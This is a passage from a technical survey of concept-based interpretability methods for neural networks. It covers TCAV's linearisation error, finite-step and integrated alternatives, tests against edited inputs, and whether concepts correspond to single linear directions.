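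Comparisons with human labels cover more concepts. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) evaluates vectors from labelled examples and vectors found without labels against the same annotated concepts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how well unlabelled methods recover the object classes in ADE20K. Sparse autoencoders recovered them better than k-means and PCA, although those two were competitive at reconstructing the activations. Activations from the vision model DINOv3 also gave much better matches than those from another vision model. Because the labels describe what is in the pictures, these comparisons can show that a method finds concepts the network encodes, but not whether the network uses them.

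Yeh and colleagues tested whether extraction methods recover the concepts that determine the outputs. Their pictures contained up to 15 shapes in random colours, but the correct outputs depended on only five of them. Each method extracted five concepts, and people saw the ten image patches closest to each one. From these patches, people correctly identified all five relevant shapes with the completeness-based method, 3.9 on average with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. The completeness-based method had an advantage because it is optimised to find directions that help recover the outputs, while PCA and k-means use only patterns in the activations. The test also gave every method the correct number of concepts, which an analyst would not normally know.

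## The error from replacing the rest of the network by its gradient

A concept sensitivity is the slope of a logit for a vanishingly small step towards a concept, but people who read a TCAV result usually want to know what a visible amount of the concept would do. The answers can differ even with a perfect CAV, because the slope may change along the way. For a step of length d along a CAV v of length one, the exact change in the logit is

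hₖ(a + dv) − hₖ(a) = ∫₀ᵈ ∇hₖ(a + sv) · v ds.

The integral adds up the slopes at every point along the step. TCAV uses only the slope at the start, S = ∇hₖ(a) · v, and the TCAV score keeps only its sign. If the slope stayed constant along the step, the change would be dS. The difference between dS and the integral is the error of local linearisation.

### Curves and kinks

For a smooth head, Taylor's theorem gives the error exactly:

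R = ∫₀ᵈ (d − s) c(s) ds,

where c(s) is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, at distance s along the step. If the curvature never exceeds M in size, the error is at most Md²/2. The sign of S is then reliable for any step shorter than 2|S|/M.

The toy head h(a) = a₁ × a₂ has a constant curvature of 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 along (0.6, 0.8), so the error is 0.48d². This matches the earlier gaps from the point (2, 1), which were 0.48 for a step of 1 and 12 for a step of 5. At (1, −2), where the sensitivity is −0.4, the logit changes by −0.4d + 0.48d², so a step towards "striped" lowers the logit if it is shorter than about 0.83 and raises it if it is longer.

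Many image classifiers consist of linear layers and the function max(a, 0), known as ReLU, so they are made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Their curvature is zero within each piece and undefined at the kinks. The theorem behind this bound does not apply to a step that crosses a kink, so setting M to zero for such a step would wrongly suggest that the linear approximation is exact.

The gradient can give the wrong sign for the effect of a large step. For example, the head h(a) = max(a₁, 0) − 0.5a₂ has slope −0.4 along (0.6, 0.8) at the point (−0.3, 0), just below the kink at a₁ = 0. Extrapolating this slope over a step of 3 gives a fall of 1.2 in the logit. The step actually ends at (1.5, 2.4), where the logit is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, up from 0 at the start. The slope changes to 0.2 when the step crosses the kink at length 0.5, so the logit returns to its starting value at length 1.5 and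 is higher for any longer step.

For a head of this kind, the error is a sum over the kinks that the step crosses:

R = Σ Jᵢ (d − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the distance to a kink and Jᵢ is the jump in slope there. In the example, the slope jumps by 0.6 with 2.5 of the step still to go, so the error is 1.5. No measurement of the gradient or curvature at the starting point can reveal how near the next kink is or how large the jump will be.

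### Saturation

A prediction can depend heavily on a concept even where its slope with respect to that concept is almost zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a single logit z into a probability, is 0.982 at z = 4, and its slope there is 0.018. For a step of −4, the linear estimate is a fall of 0.07, but the true fall is 0.48, from 0.982 to 0.5. For a step of +4, the linear estimate is a rise of 0.07, although the probability can rise by at most 0.018.

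TCAV avoids this particular problem by using logits instead of probabilities, but saturation can also occur inside the head. Suppose a measures the stripes in a picture and the "zebra" logit is h(a) = 1 − max(1 − a, 0), which rises until a = 1 and then stays flat. For a zebra with a = 3, the slope is zero, yet removing all the stripes would lower the logit from 1 to 0. If a were above 1 in every zebra photograph, the TCAV score for stripes would be 0, even though the logit depends only on stripes.

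### Linear heads

With a linear head, the approximation is exact for a step of any length. But every input then has the same sensitivity, w · v, where w is the head's list of weights, so the TCAV score is always 0 or 1, as Aslam and colleagues proved. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, ran the Captum library's TCAV implementation on 13 classifiers of skin lesions, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Moving to the last layer therefore removes the linearisation error but makes the score least informative. The product w · v is better to report there, since it is the exact change in the logit per unit of step.

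Sensitivities do vary between inputs if the analyst uses probabilities, and with more than two classes even their signs can vary. Suppose a step towards stripes raises the logits for zebra, tiger and horse at rates of 1, 2 and 0. The slope of the zebra probability is that probability times the difference between the zebra rate and the probability-weighted average of the three rates. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15. For one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.5 × (1 − 1.3) = −0.15, because tiger is now the second most probable class and its logit rises faster than zebra's.

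### Taking a finite step

The most direct remedy is to take the step and see what happens. In Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), the finite-step method of Pfau and colleagues, the sensitivity of an input is

s(x) = pₖ(a + αv) − pₖ(a),

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and α is the step size. The score for a class is the share of its inputs with s(x) ≥ 0, minus 0.5, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Because zeros count as positive, a concept with no effect on any input gets the highest possible score, and the analyst has to rely on the permutation test to rule it out.

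The score can depend strongly on α. The following table applies the same formula to logits, using the head max(a₁, 0) − 0.5a₂ and the five inputs that had a TCAV score of 0.6:

| Step size | Change, a₁ = 2, 1 and 0.5 | Change, a₁ = −1 | Change, a₁ = −2 | RCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Depending on the step size, a score measures how the network responds to slightly more of the concept or to a lot more.

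Pfau and colleagues use α = 10 in their experiments and advise others to choose a step that changes the probabilities by between 0.001 and 0.1. They tested other values on the lymph-node images, where the task was to predict which images' predictions respond most to a change in contrast:

| Step size | Average change in probability | Pairs of images ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
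| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

TCAV's sensitivities ordered only 45% of the pairs correctly at this layer. Pfau and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor approximation even for small changes, but their table suggests a different explanation for most of the gap. A step of 0.1, a hundredth of their usual step, orders 81% of the pairs correctly, and the gradient of the probability should give nearly the same ordering. The average change also grows tenfold with each tenfold increase in step size up to 10, as it would if the head were linear over that range.

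The finite step seems to account for the improvement from 81% to 94%. Two other differences between the methods could explain the rest. The effect was measured as a change in predicted probability, and RCAV also uses probabilities, while TCAV normally uses logits. Pfau and colleagues also describe their TCAV measure in one place as a cosine similarity, which would discard the size of the gradient and therefore much of the information about which images are most sensitive.

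RCAV needs no gradients, but it needs a new pass through the head for every combination of image and CAV. With 100 images and 500 shuffled CAVs, RCAV needs 50,000 passes, while TCAV needs 100 gradients, which it can reuse for every CAV. Pfau and colleagues save time by stopping the permutation test as soon as a significant result is impossible, and they report that RCAV is then four times faster than TCAV on average. The same shortcut would work for a permutation test on TCAV scores. Testing more layers requires a stricter significance threshold and therefore more shuffles per layer, so the worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

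### Averaging slopes from a baseline

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, address saturation by averaging the slopes between the input and a baseline, an input or activation that stands for the absence of information. They adapt Integrated Gradients, the pixel-scoring method that also appeared among the importance scores for extracted concepts. For an activation a and a baseline a′, their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

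ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇pₖ(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt.

The first factor is how much further *a* lies along the CAV than the baseline does. The second is the average slope along the CAV on the straight line between the baseline and *a*. The score for a class is the average ICS of its inputs, so it includes the size of the effect.

The saturated "zebra" head shows why this helps. With a baseline of 0 and a picture at a = 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average slope, 1/3, by the distance, 3, gives 1, which is exactly how much the logit would fall without stripes.

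The sign of ICS differs in meaning from the sign of a concept sensitivity. The CAV appears in both factors of ICS, so reversing the CAV leaves the result unchanged if the baseline is fixed. A positive ICS can mean that the concept is present and supports the class, or that it is less present than in the baseline and would have counted against the class.

#### Choosing the baseline

One option is a black or white image. Another is the nearest activation at which the network is completely undecided. For the last layer of a classifier with two classes, the second choice gives a simple formula:

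ICS = cos²(v, w) × (p − 0.5),

where w is the list of weights in the last layer and p is the predicted probability. If p = 0.9, a CAV with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the weights scores 0.1, but one with a similarity of 0.1 scores only 0.004. Schrouff and colleagues warn that an inaccurate CAV can therefore make the score tiny. The formula also implies that the ratio between two concepts' scores is the same for every image, however many stripes each image has, so in this case ICS explains little about individual images.

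A third option is to subtract some of the concept from the image's own activation, a′ = a − λv. The path then runs along the CAV, and the integral reduces to

ICS = pₖ(a) − pₖ(a − λv).

This is RCAV's finite step in the opposite direction. The analyst can choose λ separately for each image so that the baseline lies on the boundary of the classifier that produced the CAV. With the weights (3, 4) and constant −5 from the earlier example, the point (3, 4) scores 20 and lies 20/5 = 4 from the boundary. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) gives the baseline (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

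#### Tests on networks with known concepts

Schrouff and colleagues first trained a small network to distinguish vertical from horizontal bars, using pictures in which the bars were red or green and colour was unrelated to orientation. Changing a bar's colour altered the network's output by only about 0.001, but CAVs could still detect colour perfectly in all three layers. TCAV found a significant influence of colour in two of the layers. ICS was close to zero for colour. For orientation, it was about 0.5 with vertical bars and −0.5 with horizontal ones.

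They also trained a second network to classify colour, and compared each concept's score in the network that needs it with its score in the other. The TCAV score should be 1 in the network that needs the concept and 0.5 in the other, a difference of 0.5. Across the six combinations of two concepts and three layers, the median difference was 0 in three, 0.93 in one and 1 in two, because the scores of irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 when the CAV changed slightly. For ICS with a black baseline, the median difference was always between 0.33 and 0.56.

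The comparison does not isolate the benefit of averaging slopes along a path, because ICS also keeps the size of each effect, while TCAV counts signs. The raw sensitivities to colour were already smaller than those to orientation, so averaging them instead of counting their signs might have achieved part of the improvement.

A harder test used photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, with one network trained to recognise the objects and another the scenes. The table gives the range of median ICS differences for six concepts in ResNet50, where larger is better:

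| Baseline | Final layer | Last convolutional block | Block before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept subtracted, λ = 100 | 0.73–0.92 | 0.48–0.75 | 0.06–0.53 |
| Black image | 0.15–0.21 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Undecided network | 0.03–0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The choice of baseline changes the scores by more than a factor of ten, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret an ICS value. The scores are also smaller in earlier layers. Schrouff and colleagues attribute this to noisier CAVs in layers with more axes, and adding altered copies of the concept images to the CAVs' training data helped in most layers.

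On ordinary photographs, ICS separated concepts that TCAV could not. For "basketball", the TCAV scores for ball, hoop, floor and jersey were all 1. ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, with the floor and jersey behind. ACE ranked the jersey above the ball, but the networks and methods both differed. Concepts of race and gender had TCAV scores of 0.91 and 0.85, but their ICS values were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

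They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with average scores for the class, and 82% when they also saw the ICS values for each picture. But ICS depends on the predicted probability, and in one example where the network did not predict "zebra", the ICS values for all concepts were zero. People could therefore have guessed the prediction from the size of the scores without understanding how the network used the concepts.

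ICS needs many gradients per image, and Schrouff and colleagues used 50. If the baseline is fixed, the analyst can average an image's gradients once and reuse the result for every CAV. The subtracted baseline requires no gradients, only two passes through the head.

Multiplying by the distance from a baseline can also make sensitivities differ between inputs when the head responds to the concept in the same way for all of them. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (Obadic, Levering and colleagues, 2024) used integrated gradients in TCAV to explain predictions of household income from aerial photographs of Paris. It found that sensitivity to vegetation was highest in rich areas and concluded that adding vegetation there raises the predicted income most. But the model ends in a single linear layer. If the sensitivities were computed from the activations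 just before that layer, a step towards vegetation changes the prediction by the same amount everywhere, and the differences between areas come only from their distances to the baseline.

### Activations that no image produces

A longer step gives a better idea of the size of an effect, but it can end at an activation that no image produces. After a ReLU, for example, activations are never negative. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (0.5, 1) gives (−0.7, −0.6), which is impossible at such a layer. The head still returns a logit, but training never constrained its behaviour on such activations. Schrouff and colleagues note that if λ is large enough, every direction will seem relevant.

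A baseline made from a real image does not fully solve the problem, because the activations between the two images need not correspond to any image. The baseline may also be less neutral than it looks. The network for vertical and horizontal bars classified a blank white image as vertical with 100% probability and was usually very confident about random noise.

Even an activation that some image can produce may not represent the intended change. Schrouff and colleagues moved activations across a CAV's boundary, which flipped the linear classifier's output for the concept, and then searched for images that produce the new activations. They could find images that looked identical to the originals and left the network's prediction unchanged.

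The step size should depend on how far real activations spread along the CAV. A natural choice is the distance between the average activations of the concept set and the reference set, which scales with the layer's activations. An analyst can try several multiples of this distance and check whether the sign of the effect stays the same.

### Comparing scores with edited inputs

Editing the input avoids impossible activations and provides a standard for judging the scores. The quantity of interest is the causal concept effect, which Gupta and Narayanan give as

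E[f(x | do(c = 1))] − E[f(x | do(c = 0))],

where f is now the whole model and "do" means setting the concept to present or absent while leaving alone everything that does not depend on it.

For *CEBaB*, crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the comments on food, service, ambiance or noise, which produced 15,089 texts in total. An edit might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster" but keep a complaint about the waiter. The true effect for a review is the model's output after the edit minus its output before. Changing the comments on food from negative to positive raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model trained to predict one to five stars, by 1.90 stars on average. The same change for noise raised it by 0.75. These edits raised people's ratings by 1.84 and 0.72.

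Most explanation methods, including TCAV, estimated these effects no better than a simple baseline. To predict the effect of an edit, the baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of opinions and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. This baseline had the lowest error overall for both the direction and the size of the effects.

Linearisation is only one possible cause of TCAV's poor result. The version tested did not take the edit as an input, so it gave the same answer for a change from bad food to good as for the reverse. Its CAVs may also have mixed opinions that tend to occur together, such as those about food and service.

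*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human edits with texts from a known causal model. A program sets facts about a person, such as gender, age and department, according to fixed rules, and GPT-4o then writes an interview, medical complaint or job application to match. Changing one fact also changes those that depend on it, so the true effect of gender includes its influence on the person's department. A step along a single CAV for gender may miss that influence.

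Toker and colleagues combined CAVs with ConceptSHAP, the importance score based on completeness, and checked how often the resulting scores ranked two concepts in the right order. For three fine-tuned models, the average was between 0.33 and 0.46 depending on the dataset, whereas random rankings would average about 0.5. A method that matches each text to similar texts generated for the same dataset, using a model trained on the same task to judge similarity, averaged between 0.85 and 0.92. ConceptSHAP does not use gradients, so its failure here probably comes from the CAVs or the completeness measure rather than from linearisation.

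*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) compares TCAV scores for a classifier of facial attractiveness with the probability that changing a concept would change the classifier's decision. The two measures give contrasting results for one concept.

Rahman and colleagues provide a stronger test, because they knew which concept each network should use. They trained 16 control networks, each to detect one of four signs in skin photographs, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. They balanced the training images so that the other signs were about equally common in images with and without the target sign. They then used an image generator to produce versions of the same lesion with more or less of each sign, and recorded how the logit changed. The sign with the largest effect was the right one for all 16 networks, while TCAV identified the right sign for 11.

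TCAV succeeded for 11 of the 12 ResNet50 controls and failed for all four vision transformers. The linear heads of networks such as ResNet50, which Rahman and colleagues blame for part of TCAV's weakness, therefore cannot explain most of the failures. The edited images were also an imperfect standard, because turning up pigmentation in the generator raised the measured amount of another sign, a blue-white veil, more than twice as much as it raised pigmentation.

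## Whether a concept is one direction

With a linear head, the gradient introduces no error, but the accuracy of a concept sensitivity still depends on how well its direction represents the concept. TCAV assumes that one direction can represent "striped" in every picture. Researchers discuss this assumption under the name "linear representation hypothesis". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025 and found that its meaning varied.

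### Three properties called linearity

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish separability, a shared direction and additivity:

- Separability means that a flat boundary divides the activations of inputs with the concept from those without it.
- A shared direction means that adding the concept to an input moves its activation the same way, whatever else the input shows. In the strict version, the activation moves by the same vector every time. In a looser version, the length of the move can vary.
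- Additivity means that the activation of a combination is the sum of one vector per concept, perhaps plus a constant. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis this way.

A linear classifier can produce an accurate concept activation vector (CAV) if the activations of examples with the concept are separable from those without it. Interpreting concept sensitivity also requires that adding the concept shifts activations in roughly the same direction across inputs, because readers take sensitivity to describe how the network's output changes when a concept such as stripes appears.

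A linear classifier can separate inputs that have a concept from inputs that lack it even if adding the concept shifts different inputs' activations in different directions. Suppose a plain horse has the activation (0, 0) and a striped one (1, 2), while a plain sofa has (0, 5) and a striped one (1, 3). The line a₁ = 0.5 separates striped from plain, and both an SVM and the difference of means give the CAV (1, 0). But adding stripes changes the horse's activation by (1, 2) and the sofa's by (1, −2). If the logit is a₁ + a₂, the concept sensitivity is 1 for both objects, although stripes raise the logit by 3 for the horse and lower it by 1 for the sofa.

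A linear classifier can also fail to detect a concept that always shifts activations in the same direction. Suppose a layer has one axis, stripes always add 1 to the activation and grass always adds 2. The four combinations then have the activations 0, 1, 2 and 3. Stripes are present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no threshold separates them. The mean of these activations is 2 with stripes and 1 without, so the difference of means still equals the effect of stripes.

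When a layer represents more concepts than it has axes, the linear probe that reads a concept can differ from the vector that the concept adds to the activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many axes a layer needs if there are m possible concepts and at most k of them occur at once. If activations are sums of concept vectors and any decoding method is allowed, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If the concepts have to be read by linear probes, the number must grow almost as fast as k². Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the first requirement and roughly quadruples the second. The paper also shows that a concept's probe must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that other concepts add, which is why it can differ from its own concept's vector.

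### Why separation can be cheap

A flat boundary in d dimensions has d weights and a constant, so the analyst can adjust d + 1 numbers. To separate d + 1 points, the analyst can require a score of 1 for every point with the label and −1 for every point without it. The resulting d + 1 linear equations have a solution for any labels if the points are in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on. With 100 such images in a layer with 2,048 axes, a flat boundary exists for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, including random ones.

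Separation remains easy for somewhat larger sets. A line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings of the corners of a square. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary in d dimensions can produce exactly half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points, which is 4,098 images in a layer with 2,048 axes.

A classifier trained on random labels will be right on only about half of held-out images. An analyst who tests many concepts also needs a random-label control, because some classifiers will score well by luck. The control works like the permutation test for TCAV scores but records held-out accuracy instead. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, tested 112 attributes of birds with 100 held-out images each. If all 112 had been meaningless, about three classifiers would still have reached 60% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran a permutation test, and some of the classifiers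 at two earlier layers of the bird network failed it.

Shuffling the labels of individual images can fail to reveal that a linear classifier has learned an arbitrary grouping of classes instead of a concept. Suppose a network groups the images of each of 1,000 classes tightly around a centre in a layer with 2,048 dimensions. A flat boundary can split these centres in any way, for example by whether the class name starts with a letter from A to M or from N to Z. A linear classifier for this split would be accurate on new images of the same classes and would easily beat one trained on shuffled labels. To rule this out, the analyst can hold out entire classes, for example by training on tigers and zebras and testing on striped fabric, or can shuffle the labels class by class.

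### Four animals and no direction for stripes

Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a network can separate its classes linearly without separating a concept that several classes share. Their example has two striped animals and two plain ones at opposite corners of a square. With coordinates, a linear head can classify all four:

| Class | Activation | Tiger logit, a₁ + a₂ | Zebra logit, −a₁ − a₂ | Lion logit, a₁ − a₂ | Cow logit, −a₁ + a₂ |
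|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

No line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A boundary with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would need w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 for the tiger and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 for the zebra. Adding these gives b > 0. The lion and the cow need negative scores, and adding their conditions gives b < 0, which contradicts the first result.

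The difference of means fails too, because the average activation is (0, 0) for both the striped and the plain animals. In a real sample, the two averages would differ slightly by chance, and scaling the difference to length one would give a CAV determined by chance. With the linear head, the TCAV score would then be 0 or 1 depending on the sample.

An analyst who used only cats would not notice the problem. The step from lion to tiger is (0, 2), which gives the CAV (0, 1) and a TCAV score of 1 for "tiger". The step from cow to zebra is (0, −2), which gives the opposite CAV and a score of 0.

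The layout requires all four centres to lie in one plane, which is unlikely to hold exactly in a large layer. Suppose the striped animals also have the value 0.1 on a third axis, where the plain ones have 0. A flat boundary now separates the two groups, and the difference of means is (0, 0, 0.1). But stripes move the lion by (0, 2, 0.1) and the cow by (0, −2, 0.1), so the CAV still misses most of the change. The more realistic danger is therefore a concept that a linear classifier can detect but that moves different inputs in different directions.

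Crabbé and van der Schaar present the layout as a possibility but did not measure it. They found that linear classifiers were less accurate on held-out examples than the curved boundaries used for their concept activation regions, especially in late layers. They explain this with Cover's theorem, since late layers have fewer dimensions. But the theorem concerns how well a boundary can fit the training examples, so it cannot fully explain accuracy on new ones.

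### The same concept in different kinds of picture

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether a concept has the same direction across images in each of 46 image networks. One of their ten concepts was the change from two to three, which they studied in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-drawn spheres. Within each kind of picture, they paired every "two" with a "three" to minimize the total distance between paired activations. They subtracted one activation from the other to get a shift for each pair. They then measured the cosine similarity between each shift and either the average of the other shifts or the average shift from a different kind of picture. If the change from two to three always had the same direction, every similarity would be 1.

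| Network | Same kind of picture | Different kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on class labels | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 in 4 of 12 comparisons, no clear similarity in 8 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 |
| SigLIP, a similar model to CLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 |

Across all networks and concepts, the similarity was significantly higher than for randomly paired images in 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture, but in only 52.2% of tests between kinds. Between kinds, the proportion was 99.3% for the change from dog to horse, 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that shape looks much the same in a photograph and a sketch, while three fingers and the digit 3 have little in common visually.

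The 99.1% is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems. The average shift equals the difference between the two groups' means however the images are paired, and random pairs have no preferred direction, so almost any stable difference between the means will be significant. But the pairing also keeps the similarities below 1, because a handwritten 2 and its matching 3 differ in style as well as number. Imperfect pairing cannot explain the drop in similarity between kinds of picture, though, since both tests use the same individual shifts and differ only in the average they are compared with.

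The drop means that a CAV computed from pictures of digits may be a poor direction for three fingers. Mixing all four kinds in one concept set does not fully solve this. If the four shifts have equal lengths and are perpendicular, their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each, though a linear classifier could still detect the concept in all four kinds. An analyst can check whether a concept's direction varies in this way by computing the difference of means separately for striped animals, fabrics and furniture and comparing the results.

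The results also suggest that networks can learn more general directions. For all ten concepts, networks with more consistent shifts within one kind of picture tended to have more consistent shifts between kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues examined three of the concepts more closely, and in those networks a direction from one kind of picture classified pictures of another kind more accurately.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They prove that, under standard training and certain conditions, a network can recognize familiar concepts in new combinations only if its activations are sums of perpendicular parts, one for each concept. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, such parts accounted for only some of each activation, and models with more of this structure did better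 on unseen combinations.

### The same concept in different layers

A direction for "striped" in one layer should also have a counterpart in the next. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors, u in an earlier layer and v in a later one, consistent if

g(a + u) = g(a) + v

for every input, where g is the part of the network between the two layers. Adding u in the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect on the output as adding v in the later one.

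A ReLU can break this rule. If g(a) = max(a, 0) on a single axis and u = 1, no single v fits every step, because the step from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 while the step from −2 to −1 leaves it at 0.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if g is a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats after every step of u. A function that does not change along u also counts as periodic, so g can be arbitrarily nonlinear in other directions. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 0) are consistent for g(a) = (a₁, max(a₂, 0)). Nicolson and colleagues think a network is unlikely to have the required form, but the theorem leaves open whether real concepts have consistent vectors.

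Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "striped" in a late part of ResNet50 by measuring the distance between the two sides of the equation, which would be zero for consistent vectors. This error was clearly above zero for ordinary CAVs, though smaller than for CAVs from random images. Searching for the best possible v reduced the error without eliminating it. But the search kept u fixed at the trained CAV, so some of the remaining error may come from an inaccurate u rather than from the lack of any consistent pair.

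The inconsistency also affects TCAV scores. In a network trained on the computer-drawn shapes of Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so a check for separability would not have revealed the inconsistency.

To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues took the share p of layers at which a concept scored above random CAVs and calculated |2p − 1|. This is 1 if all layers agree, as they would with consistent vectors, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements, with 23% of values at 0.5 or lower, and 0.87 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with 14% at 0.5 or lower. Testing several layers will therefore usually confirm the sign of a concept's influence, but conflicts are common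 enough that testing one layer is not sufficient.

### The case from language models

The idea of a shared direction became popular through word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding it to "king" should give roughly "queen". If every such relation had a shared direction, this arithmetic would solve nearly all word analogies. Lee and colleagues report that the word vectors of GloVe, an early system, solved 75% of one set of analogies but less than 30% of a larger, more varied set.

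Evidence from later language models is stronger. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a linear probe that distinguished true from false statements across different topics and datasets. Such transfer would be expected if a concept had one shared direction, and many image networks lack it for numbers. Researchers have also changed models' outputs by adding directions to their activations. For example, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) concludes that experiments overwhelmingly support the existence of directions that affect outputs, but warns that estimated directions can be entangled with other concepts.

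An apparent failure of linearity can also come from testing the wrong concept. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes for "black" and "white" were 62–75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours", which depend on whose turn it is, reached 99%.

Lee and colleagues object that researchers often state the hypothesis in an untestable form. Counterexamples have refuted the claim that all concepts have linear directions, but none could refute the claim that some do. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the model, layer, concept and data, and whether the model is claimed to encode the concept or to use it. Claims about factual relations need this detail too, because two models represented frequently mentioned pairs, such as countries and their capitals, by a linear rule,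 but not rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

The main proofs that training favours linear directions apply to the last layer of a language model, but linear probes and steering often work best in the middle layers.

### Circles and curves

Some concepts need more than one direction because of their structure. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, day n lies at

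(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)).

The step from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Their cosine similarity is −0.90, so "one day later" has almost opposite directions at these two points. The seven steps around the circle add to zero, so the difference of means for "one day later" is zero, as it was for stripes in the animal example. "Tuesday" on its own still has a usable CAV, because a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the other six.

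Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle around the circle. If the model had used only one direction to identify the day, the answer would have depended only on how far the point lay along it.

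The circle still lies in a plane, so Engels and colleagues regard it as linear in the sense that it occupies a small subspace, but not in the sense that a concept is one direction. They found few other examples that they could interpret, and they do not know whether such concepts are rare or their search missed them.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains why such shapes might arise. If nearby values of a concept have nearby activations, and different values have different activations, the activations must have the same basic shape as the concept. The days of the week form a closed loop, which cannot fit on a line without putting Sunday far from Monday.

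Even concepts that could fit on a straight line may be curved. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied days, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the distance between two values' activations both along a curve and in a straight line, and compared each with the distance between the model's output probabilities for those values, measured along a curve through the outputs. If a concept followed a straight line, the two activation distances would be equal. For ages, the correlation with output distance was 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line. For months, the figures were 0.89 and 0.53.

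The correlation for ages is very high partly because distances along any two curves that pass through the ages in order tend to grow together. Changing the activations gives better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. Moving them in a straight line often made the answer jump between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

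Concepts can add together in an activation even when they are curved. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe an activation as a sum of points, each from the curve or surface of one concept. If each concept's points lie on a straight ray from the origin, this is the usual sum of directions. The researchers found that sparse autoencoders tend to divide a curved concept among many directions, each active for only part of the concept's range. Someone inspecting these directions one at a time may therefore see several narrow concepts instead of "age" or "temperature".

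## Methods that drop the single direction

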